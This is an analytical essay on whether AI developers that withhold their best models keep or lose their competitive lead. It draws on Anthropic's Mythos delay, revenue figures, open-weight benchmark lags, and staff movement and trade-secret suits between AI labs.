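Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) applied the compounding argument to countries. DeepSeek had just come close to the performance of US models at lower cost, and Amodei argued that this made US limits on chip sales to China more important. In the main passage, quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least temporarily. Because AI systems could eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

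He offered this only as a possibility and said it was unclear whether such a world would last. His argument also relies on a shortage of chips in China rather than on secrecy. American companies could sell their models to each other and the national lead would survive, as long as China lacked the chips to build or run equivalents. His claim is therefore better evidence that leaders believe a lead compounds than that withholding a model makes it compound. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping chips from Chinese competitors.

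In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei wrote that a nation three years behind a rival with powerful AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. But if AI research sped up enough, a few months might bring as much progress as three years do now, and even a short lead could give a country an overwhelming advantage in capability. By November 2026 Amodei wanted legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process he had once expected might secure the lead. His concern was safety, and he still insisted that authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

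Compounding also makes theft more damaging. AI Frontiers points out that a country that steals a model after its public release is still months behind, so to reach the frontier it has to steal the newest internal model. If China stole one that could automate research, its energy supply and willingness to build at scale might let it run the research loop faster than the developer. In 2025 Google reported that its security for Gemini 2.5 was in line with the second of RAND's five security levels. Only the fifth would stop the most capable attackers. As with algorithmic insights, the strictest protection could slow the developer's own work, and AI Frontiers warns that it could also deter recruits.

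## The view that holding a model back gives the lead away

People who think withholding a model gives the lead away argue that the lead is temporary. A developer with the best model can sell something nobody else has, but only until a rival finishes an equivalent. If the developer keeps the model private for those months, the model brings in no revenue, customers or public feedback. By the time the developer releases it, the developer may be one of several sellers. Lost sales and feedback can also weaken its next model, because revenue pays for chips and staff, and customers find faults that employees miss.

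A developer that holds a model back can miss its chance to be the only seller even if nothing leaks, because a rival could catch up entirely through its own work. This argument fits the expectation that a lead lasts only a few months, since a four-month wait takes up most of a six-month lead. It conflicts with the expectation that exclusive use makes a lead grow, which implies that a developer gains more by using its best model than by selling it.

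### How fast customers move on

In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic reported that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The company also warned investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow, and that its own safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals.

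The 80% figure means that customers take up new models quickly, but it is a poor guide to how much revenue a delay would cost. Anthropic replaces its models often, so most of its revenue would come from recent ones even if it had no rivals. A customer who cannot buy the newest Claude may keep paying for the previous one, and Anthropic then loses only the extra the customer would have spent. But the customer may leave if a competitor has something better, so the cost of waiting depends mostly on how close the competitors are.

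In September 2026, a typical group of Anthropic's customers was spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, even after accounting for those who had cut back or left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That year includes the months in which Anthropic withheld Mythos. Customers can still leave, however. Many have no long-term contract, and five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to many companies' models, open-weight models handled more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April, although Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending.

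Prices also fall as rivals arrive. The investment research company Morningstar calculates that the cost of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. At that rate the price halves about every four months, which is roughly how long Mythos stayed off general sale. However, a model that nobody has matched loses value more slowly. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by only 20% in September.

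Anthropic's quarterly revenue is hard to reconcile with a heavy loss of sales. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Second-quarter revenue had grown by 145%. Together with the $16.3 billion that Anthropic reported for the first half of the year, these rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Sales therefore grew faster in the second quarter, when most customers could not buy the company's best model until June, than in the third. The delay did not stall the business, though sales might have grown faster with Mythos on the market.

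Mowshowitz blames the third-quarter slowdown partly on the quality of Anthropic's models. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expected Opus 5.5, which he considered clearly the best model available, to restore growth. If he is right, revenue follows the best product on the market, as the argument for early release assumes.

### Amodei's account of the Mythos delay

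On 21 October 2026, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by keeping Mythos-class models from general release between February and June, until stronger cyber safeguards were ready. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to a backlash over a leaked AI safety bill. Constantin reports that this was one of nine decisions Amodei listed that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer.

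As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei knows better than any outsider what the company had and when. But when he wrote of "a several-month model lead", he didn't specify exactly how long the lead was or whether he meant the models on sale or the company's research. Outsiders disagreed about how far ahead Mythos was. The commentator Ramez Naam placed it on the ECI scale and found it narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models, whereas earlier Claude models had been well behind. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the analysis meant much. Mowshowitz accepted the comparison in thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, but noted that Claude models tend to score lower on the ECI than their abilities warrant, so Mythos's real lead may have been larger.

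Anthropic also has an interest in describing its restraint as a sacrifice. Amodei was defending the company against a critic, and his defence would have been weak if Anthropic had given up nothing. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic's reputation for responsible practices has attracted recruits and pushed other companies to copy it. He also wants laws that would slow the whole industry, and a company that is already making sacrifices for caution has a better case for laws that bind its rivals.

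Anthropic also had a reason not to say it had given up a lead, because it published its prospectus five days after the post and investors do not generally welcome such news. Before the dispute, while the model was still private, a column in Mint, *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*, described the company as racing to get Mythos ready for the market and Amodei as eager to release it. He probably did believe at the time that the delay was hurting the company.

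However, some of the delay may have been unavoidable. Mythos is larger than Opus or Sonnet, Anthropic's other main models, and larger models generally cost more to run. If Anthropic lacked the chips to serve it widely in February, an immediate release would have earned less than Amodei's account suggests. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interest, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice.

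### Withheld and used, or withheld and idle

The main reply to the perishable-lead argument is that a developer can still use a model it does not sell. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos while most customers had no access to it.

The invented companies from the argument about compounding illustrate how much this matters. Building a new model takes 8 months with a first-generation model's help and 5 months with a second-generation model's help. The leader withheld its first model and finishes its second in month 8, while its rival expects to finish an equivalent model in month 12. The table compares four things the leader could do between months 8 and 12. It ignores diffusion and assumes that the leader keeps its third model private.

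| Leader's choice for months 8 to 12 | Leader finishes third model | Rival finishes third model | Lead at third model | Time as only seller of second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the second model and uses it | Month 13 | Month 15.5 | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Withholds it and uses it | Month 13 | Month 17 | 4 months | None |
| Withholds it and leaves it idle | Month 14.5 | Month 17 | 2.5 months | None |
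| Withholds it and stops work on the third | Month 17 | Month 17 | None | None |

If the leader sells, the rival buys the leader's model when it is halfway through its own second model, and finishes the other half in 2.5 months instead of four. If the leader leaves the model idle, its staff keep using the first-generation model and complete only half of the third model's work by month 12. They then need another 2.5 months with the better model. Either way the lead shrinks by a month and a half, so the leader loses as much research time by leaving the model idle as by selling it, and an idle model earns nothing.

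In this example, a developer that withholds its model but keeps using it preserves its whole research lead and loses 2.5 months as the only seller. Withholding therefore gives away the commercial lead whenever rivals arrive before the release, but here it gives away the research lead only if the developer stops using the model or stops working.

Lost sales could still damage research if they left the developer short of money for chips. Anthropic's cash reserves are so large that a few months of lower revenue would hardly have constrained its next training run. A startup that had to show investors growing revenue before it could train anything would be much more vulnerable.

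It is unclear how much Mythos helped Anthropic's research during those four months. Anthropic interviewed the people whose advances produced Mythos and attributed the gains to human research done without significant help from the AI models of the time, though it admitted that this was the evidence it could least support in public. That finding is about how Mythos was made, and Mowshowitz pointed out that any benefit from using the model would appear only some months later.

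Later figures are consistent with a large benefit. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But code is only part of research, and by the third quarter Mythos was on general release, so these figures do not isolate what Anthropic gained from having it almost to itself.

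In-house feedback is also a poor substitute for feedback from the public. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, but more than 11,900 customers each spending at least $100,000 a year. Feedback matters more if the model is helping to build its successor. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's warning that models used in this way could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Customers might find some of these flaws first, but they might miss those that matter only in AI research.

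### The delay to Anthropic's next model

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a very large body of data. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company wanted better protection for its weights and better alignment, so that the model would more reliably do what people intend. The delay will continue if he is not satisfied by January.

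Delaying training differs from withholding a model, because the developer can't use a model in-house before it exists. It resembles a mild version of the last row of the table. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The same article reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

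The actual loss should be smaller than six weeks of progress. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would recover some, but by no means all, of the time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Researchers can test methods during the wait and include them in the training run when it starts. But Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and is moving over 100 more, including senior technical leaders, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Many of those already moved came from the teams that train and run its models, so their absence could slow the next model even after training begins.

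Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei called the delays costly. Customers have not yet had to wait long for new models, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off pretraining a frontier model "for more than a month", listing this as a business risk. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay to the public as evidence of responsibility.

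The same writer still believes that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes a delay fairly credible, but it does not show how long the delay was or what it cost. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which might suggest that investors thought the cost was small. But index funds also had to buy the shares that day, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes.

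Embedded evaluators, independent experts working inside the company, could check the dates and the reasons for the delay. Amodei has promised them access similar to that of employees. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have so far given evaluators less access than that, partly to protect their intellectual property. METR's review of Anthropic's data suggests that a narrower check of only the training schedule and staff transfers would be feasible.

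## How long leads have lasted since 2023

The three views differ on how long a developer that keeps its best model private will stay ahead. Public measurements cover only how long developers have stayed ahead with models they released. Some compare the leading companies by recording how long each top-scoring model kept its place. Others count the months until an open-weight model performs as well as a closed one.

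### Leads between companies

Epoch AI calculates the ECI from more than 50 benchmarks and has scored 168 models released since January 2023. GPT-5 scores 150. The top score rose by 11.3 points in the eight and a half months between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about one point every three weeks.

GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. By June 2026, 17 models had held the top position since GPT-4, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days, followed by o1-mini at 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84.

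The seven-week median is for individual models. Companies have stayed ahead for longer because they often overtake their own leading model, as OpenAI did in December 2024 when o1 replaced o1-mini at the top. Grouping Epoch AI's leading models by company gives the following periods.

| Company | Period at the top | Days | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to February 2024 | 352 | GPT-4 |
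| Anthropic | June to September 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to March 2025 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| OpenAI | June to November 2025 | 161 | o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | November to December 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | December 2025 to at least June 2026 | 180 or more | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |

The table omits the spring months of 2024 and 2025, when no model kept the top position for two months. Judging by the table, a company can hold the top score for about half a year, but its margin has often been small. GPT-5.2 Pro led Gemini 3 Pro by only 1.3 points, or about a month of progress. In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, with scores 0.3 points apart. In April GPT-5.5 Pro scored five points above the best Claude model on sale, but 47 days later Claude Fable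 5 came within 0.3 points of it.

Differences this small may not be real. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. It also fits the index to all its data at once, so new results can shift the scores of old models. GPT-5.5 Pro, on sale since April, scored 159.4 points in the late May table and 161.3 in the early July table. That shift is more than six times the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5, so the index cannot show which of them was better.

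The top two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are closer together than they were in 2023, when Anthropic's Claude 2, released that July, scored about six points below GPT-4. But other American developers were further back in 2026. Google's best-scoring model in early June was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 155.1 points, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both passed four months earlier. In April xAI released a test version of Grok 4.3 that scored about a point below GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

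Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart fits OpenAI and Anthropic well and Google fairly well. It fits xAI poorly, although the one-point difference between Grok 4.3 and GPT-5 is too small to prove that Grok 4.3 was worse.

### How to calculate a lag

The simplest way to measure how far an open-weight model is behind is to count the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 points in Epoch AI's table from May. The first closed model to reach that level was Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind when it came out.

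The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model arrives. By 28 May, Kimi K2.6 was more than six months behind by the same rule. An average taken only on release days would therefore understate the usual lag, so Epoch AI instead averages the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

To allow for noise in the scores, the researchers also resample the benchmark results many times, recalculate the index each time, and treat the open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is a lenient test for the open-weight model. If Kimi K2.6 passed it against Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.6's lag on release day would be counted from the release of the next leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, and would fall from 153 days to 130. If it also passed against GPT-5.2 Pro, the lag would be 74 days.

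Open-weight models were four to six months behind on average in early 2026, depending on which of two defensible tests is used. The average is four months by the generous test and six months if the open-weight model's score must be strictly higher.

### The lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI calculated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months from January 2023 to October 2025, which it rounds to three in its headline. It measured the gap at each level of capability rather than on each day. This leaves out any level that no open-weight model has reached, so a lead that is still running doesn't count until it ends.

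The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The four-month gap in early 2026 falls inside it, so the difference between the two averages is weak evidence that the gap widened. The average gap in points also changed little, from 7 to 8.

Individual leads varied far more than the averages. In 2024 DeepSeek-V2 nearly matched GPT-4, scoring 125 points to its 126, about 14 months after GPT-4's release. That summer Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and the gap between open and closed models was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

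Chinese models lagged by more than open-weight models as a group. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025 they trailed American models by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. It compares this gap to the one between open-weight and closed models because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The average Chinese lag is about twice that of open-weight models as a group, partly because Llama 3.1-405B, which closed the gap with closed models in 2024, was American. The Chinese estimate also uses a different test for catching up, which requires a model to come within one point of its rival.

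Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, so Chinese models and open-weight models are not the same group. Alibaba sells access to Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, without publishing its weights. By the one-point rule, it had caught up with Gemini 3 Pro but not GPT-5.2 Pro, so it was a little over five months behind.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) choose benchmarks differently and find a steadily shrinking lag. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they argue that a benchmark is informative only while it is hard, so they divide the history of language models into three eras and use a different set of benchmarks for each. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, DeepSeek's updated R1 model caught up after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier,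 Kan and colleagues conclude that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era.

Three eras give only two comparisons, and the second depends on which model is taken to start the agentic era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable, although GPT-5.2, released less than three weeks later, scored higher on their own tests. An open-weight model took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so by that measure the time to catch up fell by less than a third. The lag probably did shrink between 2024 and 2026, but the regular halving is partly a result of which models were chosen.

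### Lags in cyber capabilities

Governments are particularly interested in the lag in hacking skills because it is the time defenders have before anyone can download a model as dangerous as today's best. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on its own tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

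The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or taking a program apart to see how it works, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February. The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

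AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them, and a model that stops partway may lack either the hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may slightly underestimate their abilities. On the other hand, the simulated networks have no active defenders.

Epoch AI reported a longer lag in October, using a separate index of cyber capabilities. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored highest among open-weight models and matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The two results do not necessarily conflict. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat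 them. A lag that looks short before a jump will keep growing after it until a follower makes the same jump.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. It judged that the model probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This agrees with AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with models that were already at least four months old.

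### One model, five lags

Many people tested GLM-5.2, so its results show how much the lag depends on the test. Besides the cyber results, there is a comparison in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) based on the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Like the simple method described above, it counts back from the open-weight release to the first closed model with at least the same score. The last row of the table applies the same rule to Epoch AI's scores.

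| Test | Closed model used for comparison | Its release | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, from AISI | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 4 months |
| Agentic benchmarks, from Cloutier and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks, from AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
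| ECI, from Epoch AI | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 6.9 months |

For the same model on the same release date, the longest lag on any test is twice the shortest. GLM-5.2 equals GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index but is 3.5 points below it on the ECI. Lags on the ECI have ranged from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3, at the end of 2024, to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. A claim that open-weight models are "three months behind" or "seven months behind" therefore means little without the name of the test.

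Even a short lag can leave a large capability gap. According to yaroslavvb, Claude Fable 5 scored nine points higher than GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index in June.

### Tuning to the tests

Developers can raise their scores on a public benchmark without making a model much better at anything else. A company can train its model on close imitations of the benchmark's questions or tasks, and questions can also get into the training data by accident. If this raises followers' scores more than leaders', public benchmarks make the lag look shorter than it is.

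Epoch AI lists optimisation for public benchmarks among the limits of its own measurement. It reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and thinks a likely reason is that their makers optimise harder for the public ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also includes some scores that developers report themselves, perhaps selectively. Epoch AI reduces that problem by running its own tests and collecting independent results, but a model trained heavily for a public benchmark will still score well on it when someone else runs the test.

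Cloutier and colleagues had the same problem with their own results. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their combined measure, but the team kept using Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to the products Anthropic built around its models and partly to benchmarks that do not reflect real work.

Followers appear further behind on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that require models to examine the data carefully. In the summer of 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that no open-weight model had matched o1's advance on these problems, 11 months after OpenAI first released a reasoning model. The updated DeepSeek-R1, which Cloutier and colleagues credit with closing the gap after 8.5 months, had improved but had not caught up.

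The lag also differs between public and private tests across many benchmarks. In the first half of 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. The true lag on private tests may be somewhat shorter. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can lower the models' scores. Some of the private questions have also been exposed to closed developers, which would make those developers look further ahead.

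Private tests do not always show a gap of eight months or more. AISI found a gap of four to seven months on its own cyber tasks, for example. But the averages of three and four months probably understate the gap in general ability, because a follower that trains for public tests will seem closer to the leader than its customers find it to be.

### Release dates and completion dates

All of these measurements use release dates, because developers rarely publish the date on which training ended. The actual lead also depends on how long each company waited:

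actual lead = public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

Each delay is the time between the end of training and release. If both companies wait equally long, the delays cancel out and the public lead is correct.

GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Adding its 352 days at the top gives 570 days, or almost 19 months, between the end of its training and the release of Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI's actual lead was shorter, because Anthropic must also have finished Claude 3 Opus some time before releasing it. But if Anthropic waited less than 218 days, the lead was longer than the 352 days in the public record.

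For Anthropic's Mythos, the correction could change which company was ahead. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026 and count the release of Fable 5 on 9 June as its public release, a delay of 114 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which had reached the same level of capability, 47 days before Fable 5. On these dates, Mythos was finished 67 days before GPT-5.5 Pro went on sale, so OpenAI reached that level first only if it had held GPT-5.5 Pro for more than 67 days before release. If it held the model for less time, Anthropic reached it first despite releasing later.

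This calculation assumes that the Fable 5 scores describe the model that Anthropic had in February. Anthropic may have improved the model before June, or its safeguards may have lowered the scores. The calculation also relies on the ECI, which Mowshowitz thinks underrates Claude models.

Unequal delays also affect the comparison with open-weight models. If a closed developer waits 114 days before release and an open-weight developer publishes as soon as training ends, a public lag of four months corresponds to an actual lead of nearly eight. Nobody outside Moonshot or Z.ai knows exactly how long those companies wait, but the objection that American companies spend longer on safety testing is common enough that Cloutier and colleagues answer it.

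They answer that long delays are nothing new, since GPT-4 was held back almost twice as long as Mythos. If delays have shortened, the actual lead has fallen by more than the public one, which would strengthen their finding that followers are catching up faster. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-4's delay was in 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI had little competition.

### Models that nobody outside can test

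These measurements usually leave out models that their developers never release. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and it warns that leading companies do not always release their best models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. Its table lists one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician from May 2026, but gives no score for it. The measured lag is therefore the lag behind the best closed model on the market, and the lag behind the best closed model in existence must be the same or greater.

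Once a developer releases a withheld model, the public record can set an upper limit on the lead it had. A rival must have finished an equivalent model by the day it released one, so the lead can't have been longer than the time from the leader finishing its model to the rival's release. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February, as assumed here, its lead over OpenAI as measured by the ECI was at most 67 days, the time until the release of GPT-5.5 Pro. That is less than the several months that Amodei described.

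No model since GPT-4 has kept the top ECI score for as long as the 114 days before Fable 5 went on sale. At the pace of 2024 to 2026, a developer that withholds a model for four months should therefore expect one at least as good to go on sale first, unless its own model is exceptionally far ahead when training ends.

The same record is less useful for predicting how quickly rivals would match a model that stayed secret. Nearly all the followers in these comparisons could buy access to the model they were catching up with and query it. Release dates and benchmark scores do not show how much of their speed came from that access.

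## What still leaks when a model is kept private

A competitor that can buy access to a model can learn from its answers. Withholding the model prevents this, but the competitor can still hire the developer's staff, hear gossip about its methods, work those methods out alone or steal them. How much time the developer gains depends on how fast these other routes are.

### Staff who change employers

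Researchers who join a competitor remember which experiments failed, which training settings worked and what their old employer planned to try next. They can pass this on without access to the withheld model.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people, compared staff retention at AI companies. Of the people each company hired between 2021 and early 2023, Anthropic still employed 80% two years after they joined, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. That means Anthropic lost about 11% of these hires a year and OpenAI about 18%. Anthropic's losses were close to normal for the technology industry, since SignalFire (2026) put attrition among engineers at a dozen large technology companies at about 9%, presumably over a year.

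Many people who leave an AI company go straight to another. Fortune (2025) reports from the same research that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to one. These ratios show which way people mostly moved but not how many moved, since eight people against one gives the same ratio as 800 against 100. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were still too small and too young for anyone to judge their retention with confidence.

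Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, a total of 60%. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one it lost in spring 2023, but only two in summer 2026. In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one it lost, and Anthropic hired 22. Anthropic therefore probably learns more from other companies' former staff than they learn from its own, although much of its ratio reflects fast growth, and not all of its recruits came from rivals.

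Some of the people who change labs have led the work that rivals most want to know about. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's departure. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she co-founded, and reportedly rejoined OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. She was the fourth co-founder to leave the startup within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

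It takes only one person to leak an idea, so a leak becomes more likely as more people know it. The figures for DeepMind allow a rough calculation. If the company loses 22% of its staff over two years, and 60% of them join Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, each employee has about a 0.6% chance a month of joining one of the three. If people decide independently of one another, the chance that at least one of the n people who know a secret will make such a move within t months is

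1 − e^(−0.0062 × n × t)

| People who know the secret | Chance that one joins a rival within 4 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 53% |
| 50 | 71% | 98% |
| 200 | 99% | Almost 100% |

The calculation is crude because it combines the departure rate of people hired in 2021 to early 2023 with the destinations of people who left in 2025 and 2026. It also treats the people who know the most valuable secrets like everyone else, although rivals try hardest to recruit them and their employers pay them most to stay. Even so, it shows how much compartmentalisation can help. A company can reasonably hope to keep a secret among ten people for several months, but a group of 200 will almost certainly include someone who leaves for a rival. Withholding the model does not change the figures in the table unless the company also lets fewer people work on it.

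People who leave a lab cannot always reproduce its work. Alessio Fanelli, who hosts a podcast with Shawn Wang, told Schneider and Hauser in 2024 that a frontier model takes experts in algorithms, software systems and hardware, so someone with a good idea may lack the colleagues to carry it out. His examples were mixed. Two of the three founders of the French company Mistral had worked on LLaMA at Meta, and Mistral's model was better than LLaMA for its size. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020, but took more than three years to produce a model that overtook OpenAI's best.

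An employee's departure can also shrink a developer's lead by slowing its research, even if the employee reveals nothing to rivals. Axios points out that research depends on trust and long-standing teams, and that frequent departures interrupt projects.

### What the law forbids

Courts in California, where several of the leading companies are based, refuse to enforce non-compete agreements, which bar employees from working for a competitor. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, explains in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that Silicon Valley grew up partly because state law lets employees leave for a competitor. Fortune reported in 2025 that some AI companies were using strict non-competes along with very high pay to keep their researchers, but such contracts can only restrict people where courts enforce them.

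Companies can still sue over stolen trade secrets, such as source code or internal documents. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including code related to its Grok chatbot, to new jobs at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had only pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, without showing that OpenAI did anything wrong.

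xAI tried again in March, with new allegations about how OpenAI had recruited one engineer. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin found that asking a candidate about past projects was a "routine" part of hiring, and she reasoned that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable whenever they did so. On 15 June she dismissed the case for good, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that she called any further attempt "futile".

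xAI had also sued the engineer himself, who faced a criminal investigation as well. Sarah Tishler, quoted in February by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, said that if the FBI proved its case against him, xAI would have official confirmation of a theft. The dispute with OpenAI would then have been about what OpenAI knew and when. Lin's final dismissal came first.

Apple has had more success against OpenAI, in a case about hardware rather than AI models. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, which is developing its own devices. Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI had used some of them to extract confidential information about product design and suppliers. OpenAI denies this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that OpenAI agreed on 14 October not to use the disputed information while the case continues, after Judge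 Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple. It will also collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI claimed that an employee who went back to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts.

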